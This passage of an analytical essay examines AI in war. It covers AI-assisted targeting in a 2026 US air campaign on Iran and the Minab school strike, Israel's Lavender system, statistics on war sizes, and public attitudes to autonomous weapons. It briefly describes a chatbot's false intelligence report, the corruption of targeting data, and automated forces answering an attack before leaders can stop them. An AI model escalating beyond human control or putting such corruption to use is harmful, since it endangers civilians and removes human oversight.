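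Armies can still use AI. Much military work is routine, and Lindsay expects automation to do best in areas that resemble civilian offices, such as logistics, personnel and intelligence analysis. Bombing fixed sites from a list resembles office work more than fighting a battle does. But Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment argues on a Lawfare podcast that AI targeting depends on surveillance, data systems and strike forces that take decades and billions of dollars to build.

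Lindsay's account is out of date in treating all existing AI as automated prediction, because language models now help draft plans and rank targets, which is closer to judgement. These models depend on records people have kept and priorities people have set, so his argument about complements still holds.

### The parts of friction

Armies often miss information they have already collected, because their sensors produce more than analysts can look through. AI helps a lot with this. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (August 2026), the defence analyst John Arquilla describes a 2019 war game at the US Army's Fort Benning in which a small defending force with reconnaissance run entirely by AI soundly defeated a much larger attacker that relied on human reconnaissance. One game cannot show how much of the result was due to AI. AI cannot recover what the sensors never picked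 up, such as an enemy's intentions. Faster processing also creates a demand for more targets. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the British think tank RUSI, told The National in *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that commanders faced greater pressure to create targets quickly.

Wrong information is a harder problem, because software can process an outdated record just as fast as a current one. AI can also introduce new errors. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* describes a case from spring 2026, based on CNN's reporting. American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying material for nuclear weapons. Aircraft were already in the air when officials realised that the report was false. Its author had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources said that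 the report had "almost started a war". That may exaggerate the danger, and the evidence comes from unnamed officials, but the account describes how a chatbot's error could lead to a clash between two nuclear powers.

AI reduces delay more clearly than any other part of friction. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the Iran campaign, said that AI tools helped his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Some claims about speed, however, count only part of the work. A think tank linked to the United Arab Emirates calculated that the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, took 11 minutes and 23 seconds from acquiring the target to completing the attack. According to World Policy Conference's *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran*, that figure excludes the time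 American and Israeli forces had already spent analyzing large amounts of satellite intelligence and other data.

Equipment fails less often when AI predicts which parts will need repair, and Arquilla reports that the American air force does this very well. But AI is also equipment, and it tends to be brittle, working well in conditions like those it was trained on and badly elsewhere. After the school strike, Military Times cited Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier that put the American targeting system Maven at about 60% accuracy in identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The version used in Iran may have been more accurate.

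Militaries usually make new software reliable by fixing it while it is in use. Lindsay recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas pointed out that the military flew programmers to ships by helicopter to fix faults, and that soldiers in Vietnam had pinned debugging notes to the walls of trucks carrying computers. A missile defence system would have to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes. Militaries may therefore have the least time for such repairs in the wars that could be deadliest.

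A shared screen should reduce organisational confusion, but it shows only what its makers have connected to it, and people must maintain each new connection and agree on who may see what. Lindsay expects armies that rely on AI to need more human work behind the scenes, and he thinks that talk of one "human in the loop" hides the many overlapping loops in any real software system.

Among the sources of friction, enemy deception may grow the most. AI helps against jamming, which blocks radio signals, because a drone can finish its attack after losing contact with its operator, as some Ukrainian drones now do. It helps less against spoofing, in which the enemy sends false signals that look genuine, and camouflage can still fool automatic recognition. An enemy can also corrupt the data that a system relies on. Even without access to the data, the enemy can switch to tactics and targets that are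 new to the system, and it has a reason to do so when an army depends on the system's predictions.

### The air campaign against Iran

Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, called its part of the campaign Operation Epic Fury. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that it used Anthropic's Claude model through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence, and lets staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging on a screen. This reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Cooper said humans made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

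AI increased the number of targets the US military could produce in the war on Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets, and that American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. By 8 April, the White House claimed to have struck over 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that these included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Target counts are weak evidence of what the strikes accomplished, and the White House's claim that every target was a legitimate military one is false for at least one target.

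The political results were much less impressive. The opening strikes killed Khamenei and other senior figures, yet Arquilla writes that the bombing "clearly failed to cow Tehran into submission". American commanders were still launching strikes in July. Arquilla sees this as the latest in a long series of disappointments. The United States dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than on Nazi Germany and lost the war. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban held out through weeks of strategic bombing and fell only after American aircraft began supporting local fighters on the ground.

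Arquilla has long experience of American defence policy, but he clearly dislikes strategic bombing. His own list includes a partial exception, Kosovo in 1999, where he accepts that 78 days of bombing helped persuade Serbia to withdraw its troops. If one American aim in 2026 was to weaken Iran's forces, destroying hundreds of air-defence sites partly achieved that. But if the aim was to make Iran's government give way, finding targets faster could help only indirectly, because the government had to prefer the terms on offer to more bombing, and Maven did not change those terms.

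### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The site had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and the main American targeting database still listed it as military. By then, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings.

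*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) summarises the fullest account of what went wrong, which comes from Bloomberg's interviews with officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database. Seven years later, diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. Intelligence officers, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the school, and confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the site.

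Sources told CNN that the military repeatedly received alerts to recheck old intelligence, that senior officials bypassed them, and that this directly contributed to the Minab school strike (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

Estimates of the death toll vary. The local prosecutor's final count in April was 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that this included 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026) also gives 156, but a version of the same statement dated 16 March gives 168. Iranian state media claimed that 168 children and 14 adults died. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. In September a UN-backed mission reported at least 178 civilian deaths, though that number may include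 deaths from a second strike elsewhere. In March the American government had not confirmed any toll, and Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted a journalist who doubted the Iranian figures because they came only from the regime. Later counts leave little doubt that the strike killed at least 150 people.

The official findings remain secret. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible. The full investigation went to Central Command in April. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) found that by early July the Pentagon had still not asked its Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed review that normally follows such a strike. One official said the investigation was meant to replace that review. In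 October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the report back until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way.

This secrecy makes it hard to determine how much AI was to blame. Semafor's sources blame humans, while officials cited by Bloomberg list "over-reliance" on AI alongside flawed intelligence and old images. According to Bloomberg, some staff expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

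These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The error was in the record before Maven processed it, and an army can make the same mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners used databases that still listed the embassy at its old address. In Minab, AI may have added misplaced trust. People often accept automated advice too readily, but here some also seem to have relied on the software for a check that its maker says it was never meant to do, so each side could assume that the other had done it.

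Outdated data does not fully excuse the strike on the school either. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats it as evidence that American forces failed to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine old intelligence and flag reasons to drop a target, which is the kind of repair that Parnas described.

### How long a reviewer has

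Arquilla blames errors like this on tempo, meaning the air force's desire to find and hit targets as quickly as possible. He puts the average in the opening weeks at around 500 targets a day, or about one every three minutes. The American air force hopes AI will eventually let it hit 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

This arithmetic assumes that one person reviews every target in turn. Twenty people working in parallel would have about 58 minutes per target at 500 targets a day, and 72 seconds at 1,000 an hour. To spend half an hour on each target at the higher rate, the air force would need 500 reviewers on duty at once.

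Staffing therefore matters as much as tempo. If Central Command's civilian-harm team had tried to check 1,000 targets in a day, ten people working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes per target, while one person would have had 86 seconds. Cutting the team from ten people to one reduced its review time as much as a tenfold increase in tempo would have. AI's promised savings can encourage such cuts. The blog essay *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain* by chorrocks claims that twenty analysts now do targeting work that once took two thousand, though this figure does not show how many people reviewed targets in Iran.

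Arquilla's figure is still right for any step that only one person can do. If a single commander has to approve every strike, hiring more analysts gives that commander no extra time.

More time also helps only if reviewers use it to check new evidence. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are civilian buildings, and each of five reviewers has an even chance of catching each one. If the reviewers check separate evidence, all five miss a given error one time in 32, so on average about 0.3 wrong targets get through. If they all read the same record, the last four may miss whatever the first one missed, and about five get through. The Minab reviewers seem to have been much closer to the second situation, so even with an hour each, they might only have read the same wrong entry more carefully.

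A guest commentary for RUSI suggests moving human judgement earlier, when people have full information and no time pressure. This would help with fast-moving engagements, but Minab shows a weakness. Whoever first classified the site as military may have been right at the time. A judgement made in advance needs an expiry date, or someone must recheck it before the strike.

Tempo explains well why officials skipped the warnings, but it cannot explain why the database was wrong for years. In *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes* (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026), Senator Tim Kaine similarly asks why the school stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence had warned that it should come off. A slower campaign might still have hit the school at a later date.

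### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raises the same problem with people instead of buildings. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Lavender program rated how likely individual Gazans were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people. The officers said the army knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that they often spent around 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

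The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure it met the legal requirements.

The two accounts differ partly in wording, since software that combines sources to suggest who might be a militant is a decision-support system even if its owner calls it a database. The disagreement about checking is more serious, but the accounts could both be accurate, because the officers described what they did and the military described what its rules required. Without records of individual decisions, outsiders cannot tell how often the rules were followed.

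If the officers are right, lack of time does not explain the short checks. At 20 seconds each, one person could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Twenty officers working eight-hour days could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in less than six weeks. An army under attack may choose not to wait that long, which is a decision about how much certainty to demand before killing someone. With a 10% error rate, about 3,700 people on such a list would be wrongly marked.

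Armies could also measure undue trust by mixing known errors into the list and counting how many the reviewers reject. A reviewer who approves nearly everything, including the planted errors, provides very little protection and delays the process by a few seconds.

### Whether friction falls, moves or grows

AI reduces some friction, especially the delay in turning collected information into a list of targets. Much of the remaining friction moves to places where it is harder to see. In Iran, the weak points were an old database entry, an analyst's note that never reached the people who needed it, and a decision to ignore warnings. Finding 1,000 targets quickly was no longer the main difficulty. These weak points are what one would expect from Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, because software had not made data or judgement easier to supply.

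Total harm from friction can grow even as individual decisions improve. If AI halves the share of wrong strikes from 1% to 0.5% but raises the number of strikes from 100 a day to 1,000, wrong strikes rise from one a day to five. An analyst should estimate the error rate separately from the number of decisions. For Iran, even the error rate is uncertain. Arquilla counts nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals hit by air strikes in the weeks after Minab. Measured against 13,000 targets, that would be about one school or hospital in every 380, but some of the strikes may have been Israeli, and the count leaves out homes.

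The campaign also tested some parts of friction much more than others. As de Roucy-Rochegonde observed, Iran could not respond in kind, so the Americans caused most of the known failures themselves. An enemy with comparable AI would try to corrupt the databases, jam the links and imitate the signals that the software looks for. Errors in such a war could also be far more dangerous. The mistake in Minab killed many people at a school, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The false report about the Chinese ship hurt nobody, but it raises more concern about catastrophic war because China has nuclear weapons.

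## Chance and the size of wars

Clausewitz wrote about chance within a campaign, where fog or a late report can decide a battle. Chance also affects how large a war becomes. Most wars stay fairly small, but a few grow so large that they account for most war deaths.

In the Correlates of War project's data, which begin in the early nineteenth century, the median war between states caused 7,900 battle deaths, as Clauset, Walter and colleagues report in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025). The Second World War caused 16.6 million, nearly five times as many as all 38 interstate wars the project counts since 1946 combined. One war can also cause most of the battle deaths in a single year. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), states fought in 65 armed conflicts in 2025, and the war between Russia and Ukraine caused about 62% of the battle deaths.

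### Richardson's law

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson looked for mathematical patterns in wars between 1820 and 1945. He claimed that wars begin at random, with the same chance of a new one each year, so a long quiet period does not make the next year any safer. He also claimed that the sizes of wars follow a power law, which means that each time the size goes up tenfold, the number of wars at least that large falls by the same proportion.

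As a formula:

share of wars at least as large as x = (x / xmin)^-(a - 1)

Here xmin is the size of the smallest war to which the rule applies, and a is an exponent that researchers estimate from the data. A lower exponent means more very large wars. With a = 1.53, a good estimate for wars between states, about 30% (10^-0.53) of wars above the minimum are at least ten times that size. About 9% are at least a hundred times the minimum, and about 2.6% are at least a thousand times the minimum.

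These shares fall much more slowly than they do for most familiar quantities, such as people's heights. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset imagines Americans whose heights follow a power law but average the same as today. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them in random order would see a long run of tiny people and might conclude that giants had died out.

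With an exponent below 2, the formula gives no finite average for the size of wars. A single enormous war can raise the average above that of all earlier wars, so the average size of past wars is a poor guide to the next century.

### The peace since 1945

Clauset first tested Richardson's claims in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The power law, with an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07, fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. A new war of any size began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars are consistent with a constant rate.

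He then asked whether the "long peace" after the Second World War is a real change. He counted the deadliest quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. There was one large war every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and one every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To see how often chance alone would produce such a lull, he kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical record. About 62% of these simulated histories had a period at least as peaceful as the one after 1940, and about 11% had a period as violent as 1914–39.

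The postwar pace of large wars would have to continue for about 100 years beyond 2003 before Clauset could conclude, with conventional statistical confidence, that the risk of such wars had changed. If there had been no large wars at all after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter, and the war in Ukraine has already ruled out that possibility. If the risk has stayed constant, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War is about 43% per century.

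Efforts to prevent war may still have helped. Large wars are so rare that the test could easily miss a moderate improvement, and Clauset says it rules out only a dramatic one. His assumption of a constant rate is also open to dispute. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* finds that the gaps between interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014 also follow a power law. If so, long gaps are more common than Richardson thought, and a long peace is even weaker evidence of change.

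Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, go back much further. They use 565 conflicts since AD 1 that killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians, and add mass killings under dictators such as Stalin. Many of the older death tolls are little more than guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million. To check how much this matters, they repeat the analysis 100,000 times with up to a tenth of the larger conflicts removed at random. In more than 99% of runs, the tail of the distribution is still so heavy that the average looks infinite.

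The average death toll can't be infinite, because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore recalculated it with the world's population as an upper limit. After scaling past tolls up to the population of 2015, they estimate a true average of about 37 million for conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths. The average in the historical record is lower, about 18 million, because the record is too short to contain many of the worst cases.

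They also find no trend in how often very large conflicts occur. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths have come 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random at that rate, the chance of a 60-year period without one is about half. Scaling past deaths to today's population shortens the average gap to 35 years and lowers that chance to about 18%. The recent peace therefore looks less like chance when war deaths are measured as a share of the population. Clauset objects that this measure assumes population growth anywhere makes every war larger, so that population growth in Canada would mean more deaths in a war in Yemen.

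### Evidence that wars have become smaller

In 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case that people have become less violent over the centuries. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller (2019) rejects this claim as it applies to war in *Only the Dead*. He credits peaceful periods to international orders, such as the Concert of Europe after Napoleon's defeat, rather than to kinder values. He told the Mershon Center at Ohio State University that the process of escalation behind the two world wars still exists, and that any apparent decline could be luck.

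Braumoeller treats each use of force as a roll of the dice that could start a large war. Pinker replied in National Geographic that some uses of force are much less likely to escalate than others, since firing cruise missiles into Sudan in 1998 carried far less risk than invading Iraq in 2003. This is a good objection to simply counting conflicts. A review on the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) website accepts Braumoeller's evidence that states have not steadily become slower to start conflicts, but calls his case for an unchanged distribution of war sizes weak. He could not show that the exponents of the distributions before and after the Second World War differed, and then treated the distributions as identical, even though a real difference could easily go unnoticed with so few large wars.

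Other statisticians do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, study 95 interstate wars and identify 1950 as the most likely year that wars became less deadly. The date is much less certain than the decline in deadliness. PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* describes an earlier analysis by Cunen and Hjort that pointed to 1965, and Hjort told the research magazine Apollon that 1945 was also possible. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, find several changes. An earlier version, *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), puts them around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994.

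Two papers from 2026 add less than they seem to. *Pi-Change* (2026) supports the long peace, but its method assumes from the start that 1914 and 1939 are likely dates for a change, and its data end in 2007. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) combines data on battle deaths with counts of anti-war words in books. It assumes that both changed at the same moment and for the same underlying reason, which the paper itself calls a strong assumption.

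Clauset and these statisticians may both be right, because they ask different questions. The typical war could have become smaller since 1950 without the worst wars becoming any less likely. Nygård and colleagues model wars of every size, so their results can clearly show a fall in deaths from ordinary wars. Analysts of catastrophic risk need to know about the few largest wars, where the evidence is thinnest.

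None of these data sets covers the most recent wars, and the latest figures do not suggest a continuing decline. Uppsala University counted eight interstate conflicts in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its series began in 1946. They included fighting between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran. Thirteen conflicts of all kinds each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most since 1992. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) puts all deaths from organised violence that year above 255,000, compared with Uppsala's figure of about 244,600. The rise in interstate conflicts suggests a higher rate of outbreaks, but most of them were small, and eight are too few to show whether the exponent has changed.

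### How a small clash becomes a large war

A power law can arise when a war's chance of growing does not depend on how large it already is. Suppose a war of any size has a 30% chance of growing tenfold before it ends. Then 30% of wars reach ten times their starting size, 9% reach a hundred times and 2.7% reach a thousand times. These sizes follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.52.

On this account, a small incident can lead to a very large war. If two patrol boats collide and a dozen sailors die, each government might send more ships to avoid looking weak, and an ally might send some too. Every step puts more forces within range of each other, so the next accident is likely to involve more people. In 1914 a single assassination led to a European war because alliances brought in one state after another.

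Clauset and colleagues tested this idea using yearly battle deaths in wars from 1946 to 2008. For each additional year of fighting, they found about a 10% risk that yearly deaths would double and a 1% risk that they would increase at least tenfold. Falls of the same size were about equally likely. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but the researchers found no such tendency in large interstate wars.

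That result is hard to reconcile with the view that states fight because they disagree about who would win. Fighting should gradually settle such disagreements, so wars ought to become less intense over time. The researchers suggest that commitment problems may explain why interstate wars do not.

When the researchers then simulated interstate wars without escalation, none were as large as the biggest real ones. Adding escalation brought the sizes much closer to the historical record, though the simulations still produced somewhat too few of the very largest wars. The match improved when the intensity of fighting could change twice in each time step instead of once. The researchers had usable yearly changes from only 18 interstate wars, so they used the pattern of escalation from civil wars. Other versions of the model fit about as well. In the preprint, the researchers claimed that escalation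 explains Richardson's law, but in the version published in August (Clauset and colleagues, 2026), they called it only a plausible mechanism.

### What AI could change

AI could affect the rate of wars, the exponent or the upper limit on deaths. The rate would rise if AI narrowed the bargaining range or made governments disagree more about their strength. If the rate doubled and nothing else changed, wars of every size would be twice as common.

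A lower exponent would hardly affect small wars but would make very large ones much more common. If the exponent fell from 1.53 to 1.43, wars at least ten times the minimum size would become about 26% more frequent. Wars at least a thousand times the minimum would become twice as frequent, just as they would if the total number of wars doubled. In the example of tenfold growth, the chance of each step would rise from about 30% to 37%. This change would be hard to notice at any one step, but it would double the chance of a war growing through three steps in a row.

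AI could lower the exponent if automated forces answered an attack within minutes, before leaders could stop them. It could also raise the exponent by helping governments confirm quickly that a collision was an accident. Experiments have not settled which effect is stronger. After a wargame between two nuclear powers played by AI, League and Dawson (2026) conclude in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of such escalation is still unknown.

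The upper limit depends on weapons and on how far a war can spread. An ancient war in Italy could not kill people in Australia, as Cirillo and Taleb point out, but a nuclear or biological war today could. If AI made new weapons of this kind possible, it could raise the practical limit without making ordinary wars more common. With an exponent of 1.53, a limit ten times higher would roughly triple the average deaths per war, because the rare wars near the limit add so much to that average.

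A few years of AI-assisted wars can't show whether the exponent has changed. Suppose an analyst thinks 1.53 and 1.43 are equally likely, then sees five new wars above the minimum size, all less than a thousand times that size. The chance that all five would fall below that limit is about 88% with the higher exponent and 77% with the lower one. This result raises the probability of the higher exponent from 50% to only about 53%.

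Using the exact size of every war helps, but detecting a change in the exponent could still take centuries. The standard error of the estimated exponent, a, is roughly (a - 1) divided by the square root of the number of wars. Even if researchers knew the old exponent exactly, they would need about 75 new wars above 7,061 deaths for an even chance of detecting a fall of 0.1 at two standard errors. At the historical rate of one such war every three and a half years, that would take about 260 years.

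Clauset could not detect a change in the rate or sizes of wars since the 1820s, even though armies adopted railways, machine guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons and the world's population grew several times over. An analyst therefore has good reason to start with the historical exponent and require evidence before assuming a large shift.

But Clauset calls this stability "a profound mystery", and without knowing why the pattern has held, nobody can be confident that it will survive AI. Unrelated changes may have cancelled out, with Europe becoming more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. A coincidence like that could end at any time. The record also contains no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so it can't show how deadly one would be.

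Analysts could look for earlier signs in small clashes, which are common enough to count. If AI makes incidents with ten deaths more likely to become fights with a hundred, this should be visible decades before any change in the largest wars. However, small clashes may not grow in the same way as large wars. Richardson's law fits well only above about 7,000 battle deaths, and governments that let a border skirmish escalate might still stop short of a war that could destroy them.

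## Hostility, casualties and the consent to fight

To escalate a skirmish, a government needs voters who will tolerate losses and soldiers who will obey orders and kill. Hostility, which Clausewitz linked mainly to the people, makes this easier. But voters turn against leaders who lose too many troops, soldiers sometimes refuse to fight, and many people find killing hard. Machines that replace soldiers could weaken all three constraints. But because few people want revenge for a destroyed machine, they could also remove a reason to escalate.

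### Voters and military deaths

The political scientist John Mueller found that American public support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell sharply after the first casualties, and that each further drop took a larger number of casualties. If this pattern is general, a government that sends machines in first avoids the casualties that do the most political damage.

Other cases fit less well. The United States left Somalia after 18 of its soldiers died in one battle, but public support had already been falling. After the bombing of a Marine barracks in Lebanon, Americans became more willing to fight. Some researchers think voters care more about whether a war is justified and likely to succeed than about casualties.

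Polls taken during wars also cannot show how many wars leaders avoided because they feared casualties. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, therefore tested the idea with an invented news story about a planned US attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. Some people read that drones would carry out the attack, while others read that crewed aircraft or paratroopers would. One sample was 1,000 adults representative of the American population, and the other was 1,202 people recruited online.

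In the representative sample, people who read about an attack by paratroopers had 28% lower odds of giving it their fullest support than people who read about a drone attack. If half of the drone group gave the attack their fullest support, about 42% of the paratrooper group would. The online sample showed a similar gap. People expected far fewer military deaths in the drone attack, but the same chance of success and of civilian deaths, so the safety of American troops probably explains the difference.

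Drones got no more support than crewed aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that Americans already see air war as safe, because their country has lost few pilots in recent conflicts. A war against a state with strong air defences could change that.

Even the gap between drones and paratroopers may be partly due to the design of the experiment. People who read that leaders have chosen drones may infer things about the conflict, such as how dangerous the ground is. To prevent this, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, told people that the weather had determined the choice. Across three experiments, support for drones and ground troops no longer differed. The result is more convincing because Walsh was revising his own earlier finding. *Prone to Drone*, another series of experiments, did find that drones raise support because people see them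 as less risky. Together, these results suggest that drones have at most a modest effect on American opinion.

Civilian deaths may reduce public support for military action more than military deaths do. Lawfare describes an earlier experiment by Walsh in which expected harm to civilians seemed to reduce support more than American military losses did. In *Too Brutal for War*, Herzog (2026) varied the civilian deaths, effectiveness and weapon type of hypothetical strikes. Expected civilian deaths had the largest influence on Americans' support, though people also objected to some types of weapon regardless of civilian deaths or effectiveness. A government that uses machines to protect its soldiers could still lose support if those machines kill many civilians.

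### Opinion about autonomous weapons

The drones in these experiments had human pilots. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) compares support for six military uses of AI in nine countries. Support fell most sharply when a system would use lethal force without human oversight. Even so, the United Kingdom was the only country where average support for this use was below the midpoint of the scale.

Opinion also depends on what people believe about the weapons. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, describes a 2015 American experiment in which 41% supported autonomous weapons when they were described as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. Support rose to 61% when the weapons were described as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives. The experiment changed both features at once, so it can't show how much the soldiers' safety mattered.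 In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they thought autonomous weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control.

Much of this research asks Americans about attacks on terrorists, which could exaggerate support for force. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports an experiment that tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries reacted similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

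RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, found that robots had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention and that moral arguments influenced their support most. All of these studies used hypothetical wars, and people may react differently once a real war raises prices or missiles hit their cities.

### Soldiers who refuse

Russia in 1917 is the classic example of soldiers stopping a war. Early that year, the tsar's government ordered troops in Petrograd to fire on crowds protesting bread shortages and the war. Some obeyed, but then whole regiments mutinied and joined the protesters, and Nicholas II abdicated within days. The new government kept fighting Germany, but its summer offensive collapsed, partly because many units refused to attack. By December the Bolsheviks had seized power and signed an armistice.

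De Roucy-Rochegonde cites the philosopher Hannah Arendt's 1970 warning that an army of robots could let one man destroy anyone he liked by pressing a button. Arendt thought that even a tyrant normally depends on other people's cooperation, because somebody has to carry the guns. A robot army would need far fewer such people, so a leader would depend less on their consent to fight.

A government that fought with machines would still need some people to cooperate. Mechanics, programmers and operators could refuse to work, and so could suppliers, as Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon showed. A government could select, pay and watch a few hundred specialists more easily than a hundred thousand conscripts, but each specialist who refused could do more damage. Machines will probably also replace soldiers gradually. Mark Milley, a former head of the American armed forces, estimated in 2024 that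 robots would make up 25% to 30% of those forces by 2039, which would still leave many soldiers who could mutiny.

Mutiny has always been slow to restrain governments at war. Russia's soldiers had been fighting the First World War for two and a half years before the Petrograd garrison turned on the tsar. Robots would therefore matter most in long wars of attrition, which they could help an unpopular government continue. In a nuclear war lasting an hour, only a handful of officers would have the chance to refuse orders, whether or not the army had robots.

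### Revulsion at killing

Distance seems to make killing easier. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, about 65% of volunteers gave what they thought was the maximum electric shock to a man in another room. The figure fell to 30% when volunteers had to press the man's hand onto the shock plate themselves. On war, De Roucy-Rochegonde cites the writer Dave Grossman, who argues that people kill more readily from further away, and the engineer Mary Cummings, who describes computer interfaces as a "moral buffer" that makes an enemy's death feel less real.

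How much an attacker sees of the victim matters as well as physical distance. A drone can circle over one house for hours, so its pilot may see more of the victim than a bomber crew flying overhead. Autonomous weapons could remove this contact too, because nobody has to watch. The Israeli officers who reportedly only glanced at each name from Lavender already had little such contact. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) cites campaigners' fear that such weapons reduce people "to data points".

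Soldiers' emotions sometimes save lives, but frightened or vengeful troops also kill people they should have spared. Whether machines would kill more people than soldiers in the same situation depends largely on their orders, and no one has good data on this yet.

### Retaliation for a lost machine

Emotion also affects what a government does after an attack on its forces. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019, Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million. President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike.

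Such pairs of incidents differ in many ways besides the crew. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) held the rest constant by running the same crisis seven times with 28 players who had military experience. The fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone, and three lost a crewed aircraft and its crew of four. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

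All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Lin-Greenberg considers seven games too few for statistical inference, but if the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to strike anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is one in 35.

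The games could not show whether the deaths or the mere presence of a crew mattered, because every loss of a crewed aircraft killed everyone on board. A survey of 158 American military officers separated the two effects. On average, officers chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

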